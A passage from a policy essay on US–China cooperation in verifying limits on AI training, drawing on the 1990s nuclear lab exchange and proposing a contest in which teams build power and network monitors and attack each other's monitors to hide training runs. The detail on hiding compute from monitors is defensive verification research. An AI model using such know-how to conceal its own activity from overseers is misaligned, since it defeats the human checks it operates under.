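The main result was a week-long demonstration, held near Beijing in mid-1998, of how to guard and account for nuclear material. The Chinese provided a vault-like room, the material and the instruments to measure it. The Americans provided security sensors, a computer that controlled entry and displayed alarms, and accounting software. To prepare, scientists from both countries had worked together on the specifications and drafted a joint glossary.

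In another project, the two sides compared computer models for tracing airborne material back to its source, which could help verify the test ban. The Americans also held a workshop in Beijing in August 1997 on how weapons scientists can help control nuclear exports. Eighteen scientists traveled 28 hours to attend. The Chinese government issued new export rules the same week.

China turned down the project that would have revealed the most about its past nuclear tests. In 1996 the Americans proposed a joint study of tremors from mining in both countries, so that analysts would not mistake them for nuclear tests. The academy said the work was outside its field. The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had run China's tests, feared that the data would reveal how powerful past explosions had been. The fear was reasonable, since the Americans used the tunnel data for that purpose.

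### The Cox Report

In 1995 a Chinese informant gave the CIA evidence that China had detailed information about an American warhead, the W88. A US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox, set up in 1998 to investigate exports of missile and space technology, examined the case. In May 1999 it publicly reported that China had stolen secrets about the W88 and six other warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. The committee also alleged that the laboratory exchange had helped Chinese visitors collect intelligence and approach American weapons scientists.

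The evidence of espionage was much stronger than the case against the exchange. An expert panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified warhead information by spying, though it thought China had probably used the information to improve its own designs rather than to copy American ones. But the W88 evidence surfaced in 1995, before the exchange's workshops and joint projects began, so they cannot explain that leak, although earlier visits could have contributed.

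In *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*, Di Capua (1999) objected that the committee ignored the precautions Livermore had taken from the start. In *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky complained that the committee had not weighed the costs of scientific cooperation against the benefits. Di Capua worked at Livermore and Hecker had promoted the exchange, so both had reason to defend it. The Jeremiah panel had less of a stake, and it also advised the government to assess the value of scientific contacts rather than abandon them.

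The contacts did have a drawback. Hecker believes that Chinese weapons scientists wanted above all to learn how American laboratories worked, and that they later rebuilt their academy along similar lines. They learned this partly from visits and partly from colleagues who had trained in the United States. The academy is now a much stronger weapons laboratory, and it could have gained much from these contacts even if nobody passed on a secret.

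The affair damaged people in both countries. Los Alamos fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist whom the FBI suspected of spying for China. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage, but they persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement without bail. Lee eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. Hecker disapproves of the prosecution but calls Lee's security violations egregious.

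Many people in China believed the charge that the country's nuclear scientists owed their success to theft. Hu Side, the academy's former head, told Hecker that the report had badly hurt both him and Qian Shaojun, the general in charge of nuclear weapons research. Some of the programme's pioneers felt that even their families believed the charge.

The Chinese government cut off contact with the American weapons laboratories, and Washington also strongly discouraged such contact. When the Bush administration tried to revive the exchange in 2003, General Qian asked for a letter stating that the past work had been legal and mutually beneficial. American officials would accept "legal" but not "beneficial", and the exchange never resumed. In 2014 the physicist Hui Zhang suggested starting again with less sensitive work, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by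 Lingering Suspicions* (2014).

Some cooperation continued because it did not involve the weapons laboratories. American and Chinese civilian organisations improved security around radioactive material before the 2008 Beijing Olympics. Hecker, by then at Stanford University, held workshops with Chinese weapons scientists on nuclear terrorism, mostly in Beijing because China had restricted their foreign travel. The United States lost a source of information through the break, but China was not isolated, because the Chinese academy continued to work with Russia's weapons laboratories.

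### The American and Soviet seismologists

An earlier exchange between American and Soviet scientists had gone much further. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up seismic stations near American and Soviet nuclear test sites. By July, American seismologists had instruments running near the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. The Reagan administration opposed a complete test ban, partly because it said nobody could verify one, and the scientists wanted to show that verification was possible.

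When the Soviet authorities resumed testing in 1987, they made the Americans switch off their instruments during the explosions. But in 1988 the two governments carried out their own joint experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site.

| Condition | American–Soviet project | American–Chinese exchange |
|---|---|---|
| American participants | A private group and university seismologists | Government weapons laboratories |
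| Main work | Seismic measurements near both countries' test sites | Guarding nuclear material; China declined joint seismic work |
| Testing policy | The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had suspended tests and wanted a ban | China was still testing when the exchange began |
| Experience | Comparable: eventually 1,054 American and 715 Soviet tests | Very unequal: 1,054 American and about 45 Chinese tests |
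| Political threat | A sceptical White House | Accusations of espionage in Congress |

Gorbachev's support probably mattered most. Allowing foreign instruments in Kazakhstan helped him show that he was serious about a test ban, while Chinese leaders in 1996 would have gained little from a study that might expose their past tests. The American side also faced less political risk in 1986, because a private group did not need to defend a weapons laboratory's secrets before Congress.

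The seismologists could also gather useful information from outside the test site, without seeing a weapon. Measuring a data centre's power use from outside would resemble their work more than taking apart a Huawei chip would, and Chinese officials might approve it more readily.

### Whether Beijing could make others comply

A treaty might fail in China even if national leaders intended to comply, because they would rely partly on provincial and city officials to enforce it. Those officials' careers benefit from growth and investment, which AI companies bring. Anhui province, for example, is home to the speech-recognition company iFlytek, and Guizhou has built a large cloud-computing industry. Officials in such places might warn a company that inspectors were coming, delay the visit or help the company alter its records.

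Similarly, while the central government was carrying out a national clean-air plan between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting emissions, disabling monitors and delaying enforcement. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the local authorities.

Companies may also break the rules without local help. The shopping company Pinduoduo put code in its app that exploited flaws in Android phones to collect users' data and interfere with rival apps. Its internal oversight was too weak to stop this. If an AI company with equally weak oversight decided to hide chips or split up a training run, its staff might not stop it.

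No Chinese regulator is independent of the Party, so regulators would struggle to resist political pressure to ignore a case. China ran into this problem in the early 2000s when it tried to give the electricity industry an independent regulator. A treaty that relied on an independent Chinese AI agency would therefore be weak.

Beijing can enforce what it cares about most. In November 2020 the authorities stopped the financial company Ant Group's initial public offering, which would have been the largest in history, days before it was due. The internet regulator also makes companies obey its rules on political content. Civil nuclear power is a more encouraging example, because Chinese regulators who answer to Party-led ministries work alongside IAEA inspectors. Technical competence and outside access seem to matter more in that case than formal independence.

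This reply is persuasive if AI limits become a top priority and stay one. But central inspectors had years to catch polluting factories in Hebei, whereas a company could finish a secret training run in 100 days. The leadership's priorities could also change. If China learned to make the most advanced chips in large numbers, it would have less to fear from foreign sanctions and might be more tempted to break an agreement.

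China has comparable reasons to doubt the United States. In the 2025 white paper, China complains that "a certain country" withdrew from two treaties, one on missile defences and one on intermediate-range missiles. The United States did leave both, though it accused Russia of violating the second. American law also lets the president refuse a chemical weapons inspection on national security grounds.

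American companies have also broken important rules. After the investigations into missile technology that led to the Cox Report, the satellite companies Loral and Hughes paid fines of $14 million and $32 million over export violations involving China. In either country, inspectors would need the right to choose a site themselves and enter it before the company or local officials could prepare.

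## Bringing Chinese researchers into verification work

Chinese researchers could help AI verification most by trying to break the devices that both countries might one day install in their data centres. Laws in both countries leave room to start with published designs and old chips. They leave much less room for work on Huawei's chips or inside an operating data centre, although a treaty would eventually need both kinds of work.

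### The case for including them

The case rests on four premises, some stronger than others. One is that each country must trust instruments it does not control. The United States would need to believe the readings from a meter in a Chinese data centre, and China would need to believe that the meter was not also collecting secrets. This premise is sound for taps, meters and neutral data centres, but it doesn't apply to the search for hidden sites, where each country can use its own satellites and spies.

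Advocates also say that people trust what they helped to design and tried to break. The history of cryptography partly supports them, though the chance to attack a design seems to matter more than who wrote it. In 1997 the US standards institute, NIST, invited cryptographers everywhere to propose a new encryption method and attack each other's proposals. It chose a Belgian design, which the US government later approved for top-secret information. NIST also adopted a random-number generator that the National Security Agency had helped to write. Researchers showed in 2007 that the generator could hide a backdoor, and NIST dropped it in 2014.

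But letting anyone attack a design does not persuade everyone to trust it. China still requires home-grown encryption in many government systems, although its cryptographers could study the Belgian design as freely as anyone. Even if a Tsinghua engineer found nothing wrong with a meter, China's security ministry would probably still want its own people to test it. Joint research would help persuade the ministry only if it produced designs and results that its people could check.

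Verifying Chinese hardware clearly requires people who know it. Inspectors can measure a Huawei chip's speed from outside, but an engineer who knows how the chip behaves when it overheats or corrects errors would save them many false alarms. The people who know the chips best work for Huawei and are the least free to talk. University researchers who program the chips know less about the circuits but could still tell inspectors which readings are normal.

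Finally, negotiators need advisers from their own country, because a Chinese official who cannot judge an American proposal will probably reject it or ask for a delay. The 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground explosions, which required intrusive inspections, according to a War on the Rocks article about limits on AI. An AI agreement could likewise leave out whatever one side's experts do not yet know how to check. Good advisers can also find loopholes, but a government as capable as China's would find them anyway if it looked.

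These arguments do not depend on a treaty being likely. A RAND paper of May 2026, summarised in Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), starts from the premise that keeping future engagement with China possible serves American interests. The paper proposes five lines of effort for preserving that possibility. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants Washington to go further and use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

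Others would keep verification out of official talks. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues for a modest exchange of technical practices, without arms-control bargaining or discussion of export controls or access to American models. Its advice is about government talks, so universities could still do the groundwork on verification.

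### Whether separate work would do as well

Chinese and foreign researchers could instead develop verification methods separately, in the spirit of Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel". Nobody would accidentally break an export law or reveal a secret. China would get its own advisers and its own specialists in Chinese hardware, so separate work would satisfy two of the four premises.

It would do much less to build trust in the instruments. Suppose a Chinese meter reports 4 million chip-days at a site and an American one reports 4.6 million. The difference is about a fifth of what a secret run of 10²⁶ operations would need. It could mean cheating, a faulty meter or different definitions of a chip-day, and the diplomats would have no shared test results they could use to determine which.

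Separate teams also have less reason to reveal flaws. An American team that learned how to fool the Chinese meter might keep quiet in case the flaw became useful. Joint work does not fully solve this, since either government could tell its testers to hold back their best attack. But when several teams attack the same device in public, another team may well find the flaw and publish it.

The most useful arrangement is probably for each side to build its own devices and for both sides to attack all of them. This would keep most of the benefit of joint work and expose fewer secrets.

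### What cooperation could cost

Sceptics fear that China would use the work to catch up. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that Beijing uses all the tools of state power to secure as much asymmetry as it can in Chinese companies' favour. If they are right, organisers need to be careful about what they share. A Chinese company would gain little from the design of a power meter but could learn a great deal from seeing how an American company connects 50,000 chips and keeps them busy.

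Sharing safety research can also leak capabilities in less obvious ways. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could also be used to train a model to carry them out. Research on how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which help developers who are short of chips. Verification looks safer. Bucknall and colleagues weighed the risks of several areas of safety research and judged verification mechanisms and shared protocols suitable for cooperation between rivals.

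The work could also teach people how to cheat, because someone who has spent a year attacking a network tap will know its weaknesses. Security engineers usually accept this risk because a device that is safe only while its design stays secret will fail as soon as a spy gets the design. A good device relies instead on secret keys and on random choices that inspectors make at the last moment.

Advocates say less about how long a joint project would take. Lawyers, translators and travel permits would slow every step, and a team from only the United States and its allies could probably build a working prototype sooner. A joint project should therefore run alongside that team's work without delaying it.

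### American barriers

American export law can treat a conversation as an export. If an engineer in California explains controlled chip technology to a Chinese citizen who is not a permanent US resident, the employer may need the same licence it would need to send the drawings to Beijing. The rule applies to universities as well as companies. It does not cover public information, or research whose results the researchers intend and are free to publish. An open verification project would mostly be exempt, but confidential work with a chip company would not.

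Some of the best-qualified Chinese partners are on the US Entity List. They include the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which built the warhead inspection system, and the Beijing Institute of Technology, whose cryptographers work on verifiable neural networks. Few university lawyers would encourage researchers even to discuss published work with them.

Working with Huawei's chips carries a separate legal risk. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's advanced Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules, but said it did not intend to punish people who obtained a chip only to analyse what it could do. A laboratory could therefore take one apart, but monitoring a working Huawei cluster would be much riskier. According to CGAIG, service providers as well as chip users can face penalties when this part of the law applies, so an engineer who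 installs a tap could be penalised too.

In August 2026 the Pentagon told 30 universities to audit their cooperation with foreign institutions on its research-security list, according to a trade bulletin from the Shenzhen city government. A university that depends on Pentagon grants has a strong reason to drop a listed partner, whatever the project is about.

The rules also change quickly. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes how, in January 2026, Washington reopened a path for sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China while members of Congress considered restricting remote access to such chips through the cloud. According to the Shenzhen bulletin, in June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two AI models, and by 6 July it had withdrawn an export-control order on Anthropic's main model. A project that relied on remote access to American chips or models could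 lose that access partway through.

### The distillation dispute

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported that month. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models.

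China called the accusation groundless. It had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, Reuters reported in November. That defence is only a partial answer, since using a standard technique can still break a contract. After Washington ordered its civilian agencies in October to stop using Chinese AI, the commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction" and said that Chinese companies had always aimed to offer safe and reliable services, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

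The dispute over model copying makes joint tests of AI models harder. Safety testing and copying can both involve sending a model thousands of questions, so American developers have a new reason to refuse Chinese testers access. The dispute should matter much less for joint work on hardware verification, because nobody can copy a model from a power meter's readings.

Distillation is also a problem for the treaty. If a developer can get a capable model with less computing by training it on the outputs of someone else's model, a limit on the size of training runs will constrain that developer less.

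### Chinese barriers

Several Chinese laws could apply to the same project, and the broadest of them are also the vaguest.

| Rule | What it restricts | Whom it binds | What stays possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Secrets Law | Revealing secrets; foreign travel by people who handle them, including for a time after they change jobs | Everyone; the travel limits apply to people in classified posts | Work on public material by people who have never held such a post |
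| Counter-Espionage Law | Unlawfully giving foreigners documents or data that bear on national security and interests, even if unclassified | Chinese citizens and foreigners | Published research, though the law sets no clear boundary |
| Data-export rules | Sending "important data" abroad without an official assessment, with further rules for personal information | Organisations that hold the data | Sending data from academic cooperation that includes neither type |
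| Rules on software flaws (2021) | Giving unpublished flaws to foreigners other than the product's maker | Researchers and companies | Telling the maker; publishing after a fix |
| Overseas NGO Law | Foreign non-profits running or funding activities in China without an office or a Chinese partner | Foreign non-profits and their partners | Meetings abroad; exchanges between universities, under separate rules |

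The rules on software flaws would matter most for a project in which researchers attack devices. If a Shanghai team found a flaw in an American tap, it could tell the tap's maker but not the other foreign researchers. If a Chinese company made the tap, the company would have to report the flaw to the industry ministry within two days. American participants would worry that Chinese intelligence might then exploit the flaw.

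The newest barrier is the list of AI export controls that the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry proposed on 16 October 2026. The draft adds 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The ministries took comments until 15 November. Until the final catalogue takes effect, exporters must register before they sell one of these technologies abroad, license it for foreign use or let a foreigner take control of its owner.

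The proposed ban covers systems that write malicious code, along with models trained on the state's most sensitive data. The list of technologies that need a licence is longer and includes AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. According to Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a model's core technology would need a licence if any of these were true:

- training it took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
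- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world

To enforce the export rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Chinese officials would need to know how much computing a company had used. The rule could therefore create demand inside China for ways to measure computing use, and a treaty inspector would need the same information.

The draft also covers design technology for AI chips with stacked components, as Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports. A Huawei engineer might therefore need a licence to explain such a chip to foreign inspectors.

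Much would still be possible. Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers is exempt. A ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that companies would get automatic licences to release AI technology as open source, do joint research with foreign resources or help write international standards. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), foreigners could also keep using Chinese models over the internet. They could therefore still test how the models behave.

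The ministry gives safety as one reason for the controls, saying in its published answers that they should prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. But officials also want to keep valuable technology in China. Rong links the draft to the case of Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta. The National Development and Reform Commission blocked the sale in April 2026.

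Travel is harder to predict because the limits are informal. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Other specialists still travel. Concordia, for example, visited San Francisco in October 2026. A university cryptographer is probably freer to attend a meeting abroad than an engineer at a leading AI company.

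### The danger to the researchers

A participant could lose a career or go to prison if a project went wrong, while its organisers might lose a grant. Many Chinese-born scientists in the United States know what happened to Wen Ho Lee. In one later case, prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 with hiding ties to China when he applied for government money. They dropped the case a year later. Wilful violations of American export law carry up to 20 years in prison.

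Chinese researchers face vaguer rules and heavier penalties, including death for the gravest cases of espionage. Officials can decide after a meeting that something a researcher said there concerned national security, and the researcher would have little chance of proving them wrong. Working with an American government laboratory would probably be riskier than working with a British university.

To reduce these risks, organisers should invite Chinese researchers through their employers and ask for written approval, even though this shows the plan to the Party committee. They should not recruit people who have done classified work, and should never ask for unpublished information or pay anyone privately. If the project publishes every design and measurement, participants can point out that everything foreigners learned from them is public. But these precautions would not protect someone a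 government had decided to punish as an example, and organisers should say so before anyone agrees to take part.

### What to share, and who would object

The sensitivity of verification work depends on the hardware and on how close researchers get to real AI projects.

| Work | What the two sides could share | Who would object |
|---|---|---|
| Published cryptography and open test methods | Papers, code, definitions and sample workloads | People who oppose all technical contact with China; testers of dangerous abilities, if the methods reveal how to train those abilities |
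| Prototypes on old chips | Device designs, power and traffic readings, error rates | University lawyers and research-security officials |
| Attacks on prototypes | Successful attacks, once the maker has had time to respond | Both countries' intelligence agencies, which might prefer to keep the flaws for themselves |
| Access to live data centres | Agreed answers only, such as "pass" or "fail" | AI companies, chipmakers, cloud customers and both armed forces |

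Researchers could start on the cryptography and the prototypes using old chips without new permission from either government, if they chose their partners carefully. Before they test attacks, they need to agree on who will be told of a flaw and when. Work in live data centres needs the approval of both governments, and professors should not try to arrange access informally.

Some devices would cause objections even on an old chip. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* describes chips that work only with a special licence, and Chinese researchers could hardly help to build those. A power meter that only takes readings would be much easier for them to defend at home.

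### Choosing a format

Singapore is the obvious neutral host because it already brings Chinese and Western safety researchers together. But American officials worry about chips being smuggled through Singapore, and after the Manus affair, Chinese officials may look closely at any AI technology that moves there. A public university with a small rack of old hardware should be able to reassure both governments.

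Open-source prototypes are in the best legal position because both countries' export rules favour published technology. They also let government testers examine a device without meeting anyone. The Chinese exemption covers only technology that is already public, so a team could not rely on it when sending a partner unpublished drafts about a listed technology. It is therefore safest to publish work before discussing it with partners.

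The Tsinghua–Brookings dialogue is a precedent for parallel teams that compare results. Each side released its own research reports, according to CISS, the Tsinghua centre that co-runs the dialogue. The same arrangement would suit engineering, because each team could use its own money and keep its laboratory closed to the other. The teams would still need a shared test, because without one they would only be exchanging papers.

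Fellowships are cheap, and a year in the same laboratory builds more trust than a conference does. But most of the risk falls on the fellow, who has to go home and explain what they did. In the United States, colleagues would also have to consider whether each design file they opened in front of the fellow contained export-controlled technology. Fellowships would work better in a third country, after a joint project had shown what both governments tolerate.

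State laboratories in both countries have the most relevant experience. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, want more scientists and technical experts in unofficial talks, with American national laboratories playing a key role. Both work at Sandia, which took part in the 1990s exchange, and they name its Cooperative Monitoring Center as one possible organiser. The centre has extensive monitoring expertise, but because it belongs to a weapons laboratory, it is also the kind of partner most likely to alarm Congress and China's security services. At first it could advise the American team from within the United States.

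Camp and Bachman also suggest that the United States work with Britain and Japan if cooperation with China proves impossible. That would keep the research going, but it would give Beijing no reason to trust the result.

### A first project

A good first project would be a public contest to detect hidden training on 16 old chips in Singapore. The chips could be Nvidia's V100, a 2017 model that is too slow to fall under the main American limits on AI chips.

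A university in Singapore would own the rack and act as referee. One team would come from a Chinese university that is not on the Entity List, and the other from an American or British university. The Safe AI Forum and Wang Dong's institute at Peking University, which worked together on the November 2026 paper, could recruit the teams. Each side would pay its own costs, so that no foreign non-profit had to fund work in China. The project would take about a year:

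1. The teams publish the rules and a list of definitions in both languages, and lawyers check the plan against both countries' laws.
2. Each team builds a monitor from ordinary parts: a power meter, a network tap and software to interpret the readings.
3. The referee runs 60 sessions of a few hours each. In 30 of them, chosen at random, it hides a training run among ordinary chatbot work.
4. Each team says which sessions contained training. It commits to its answers cryptographically before the referee reveals the truth.
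5. The teams spend three months trying to fool each other's monitors, and the referee repeats the sessions with the best attacks.

Thirty hidden runs are enough for a useful result. A monitor that missed one run in ten would have about a 4 percent chance of catching all 30, since 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04. The 30 honest sessions would measure how often each monitor raised a false alarm, which matters as much to a company that has done nothing wrong.

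The Singapore university would be the legal maker of both monitors, so that the Chinese team could report flaws to it under the 2021 rules. At the end, the university would publish the designs, readings, error rates and successful attacks. Each team would also write a short briefing for its own government.

The organisers should stop the project at once if either government demands unpublished results, or if a participant is questioned or barred from travelling because of the project. If the attacks still hide more than three of the 30 training runs from both monitors after one redesign, the teams should publish the failure and disband. If a monitor does better than that, the next test would need Huawei chips or a working data centre, and the project should continue only if both governments approve that test.
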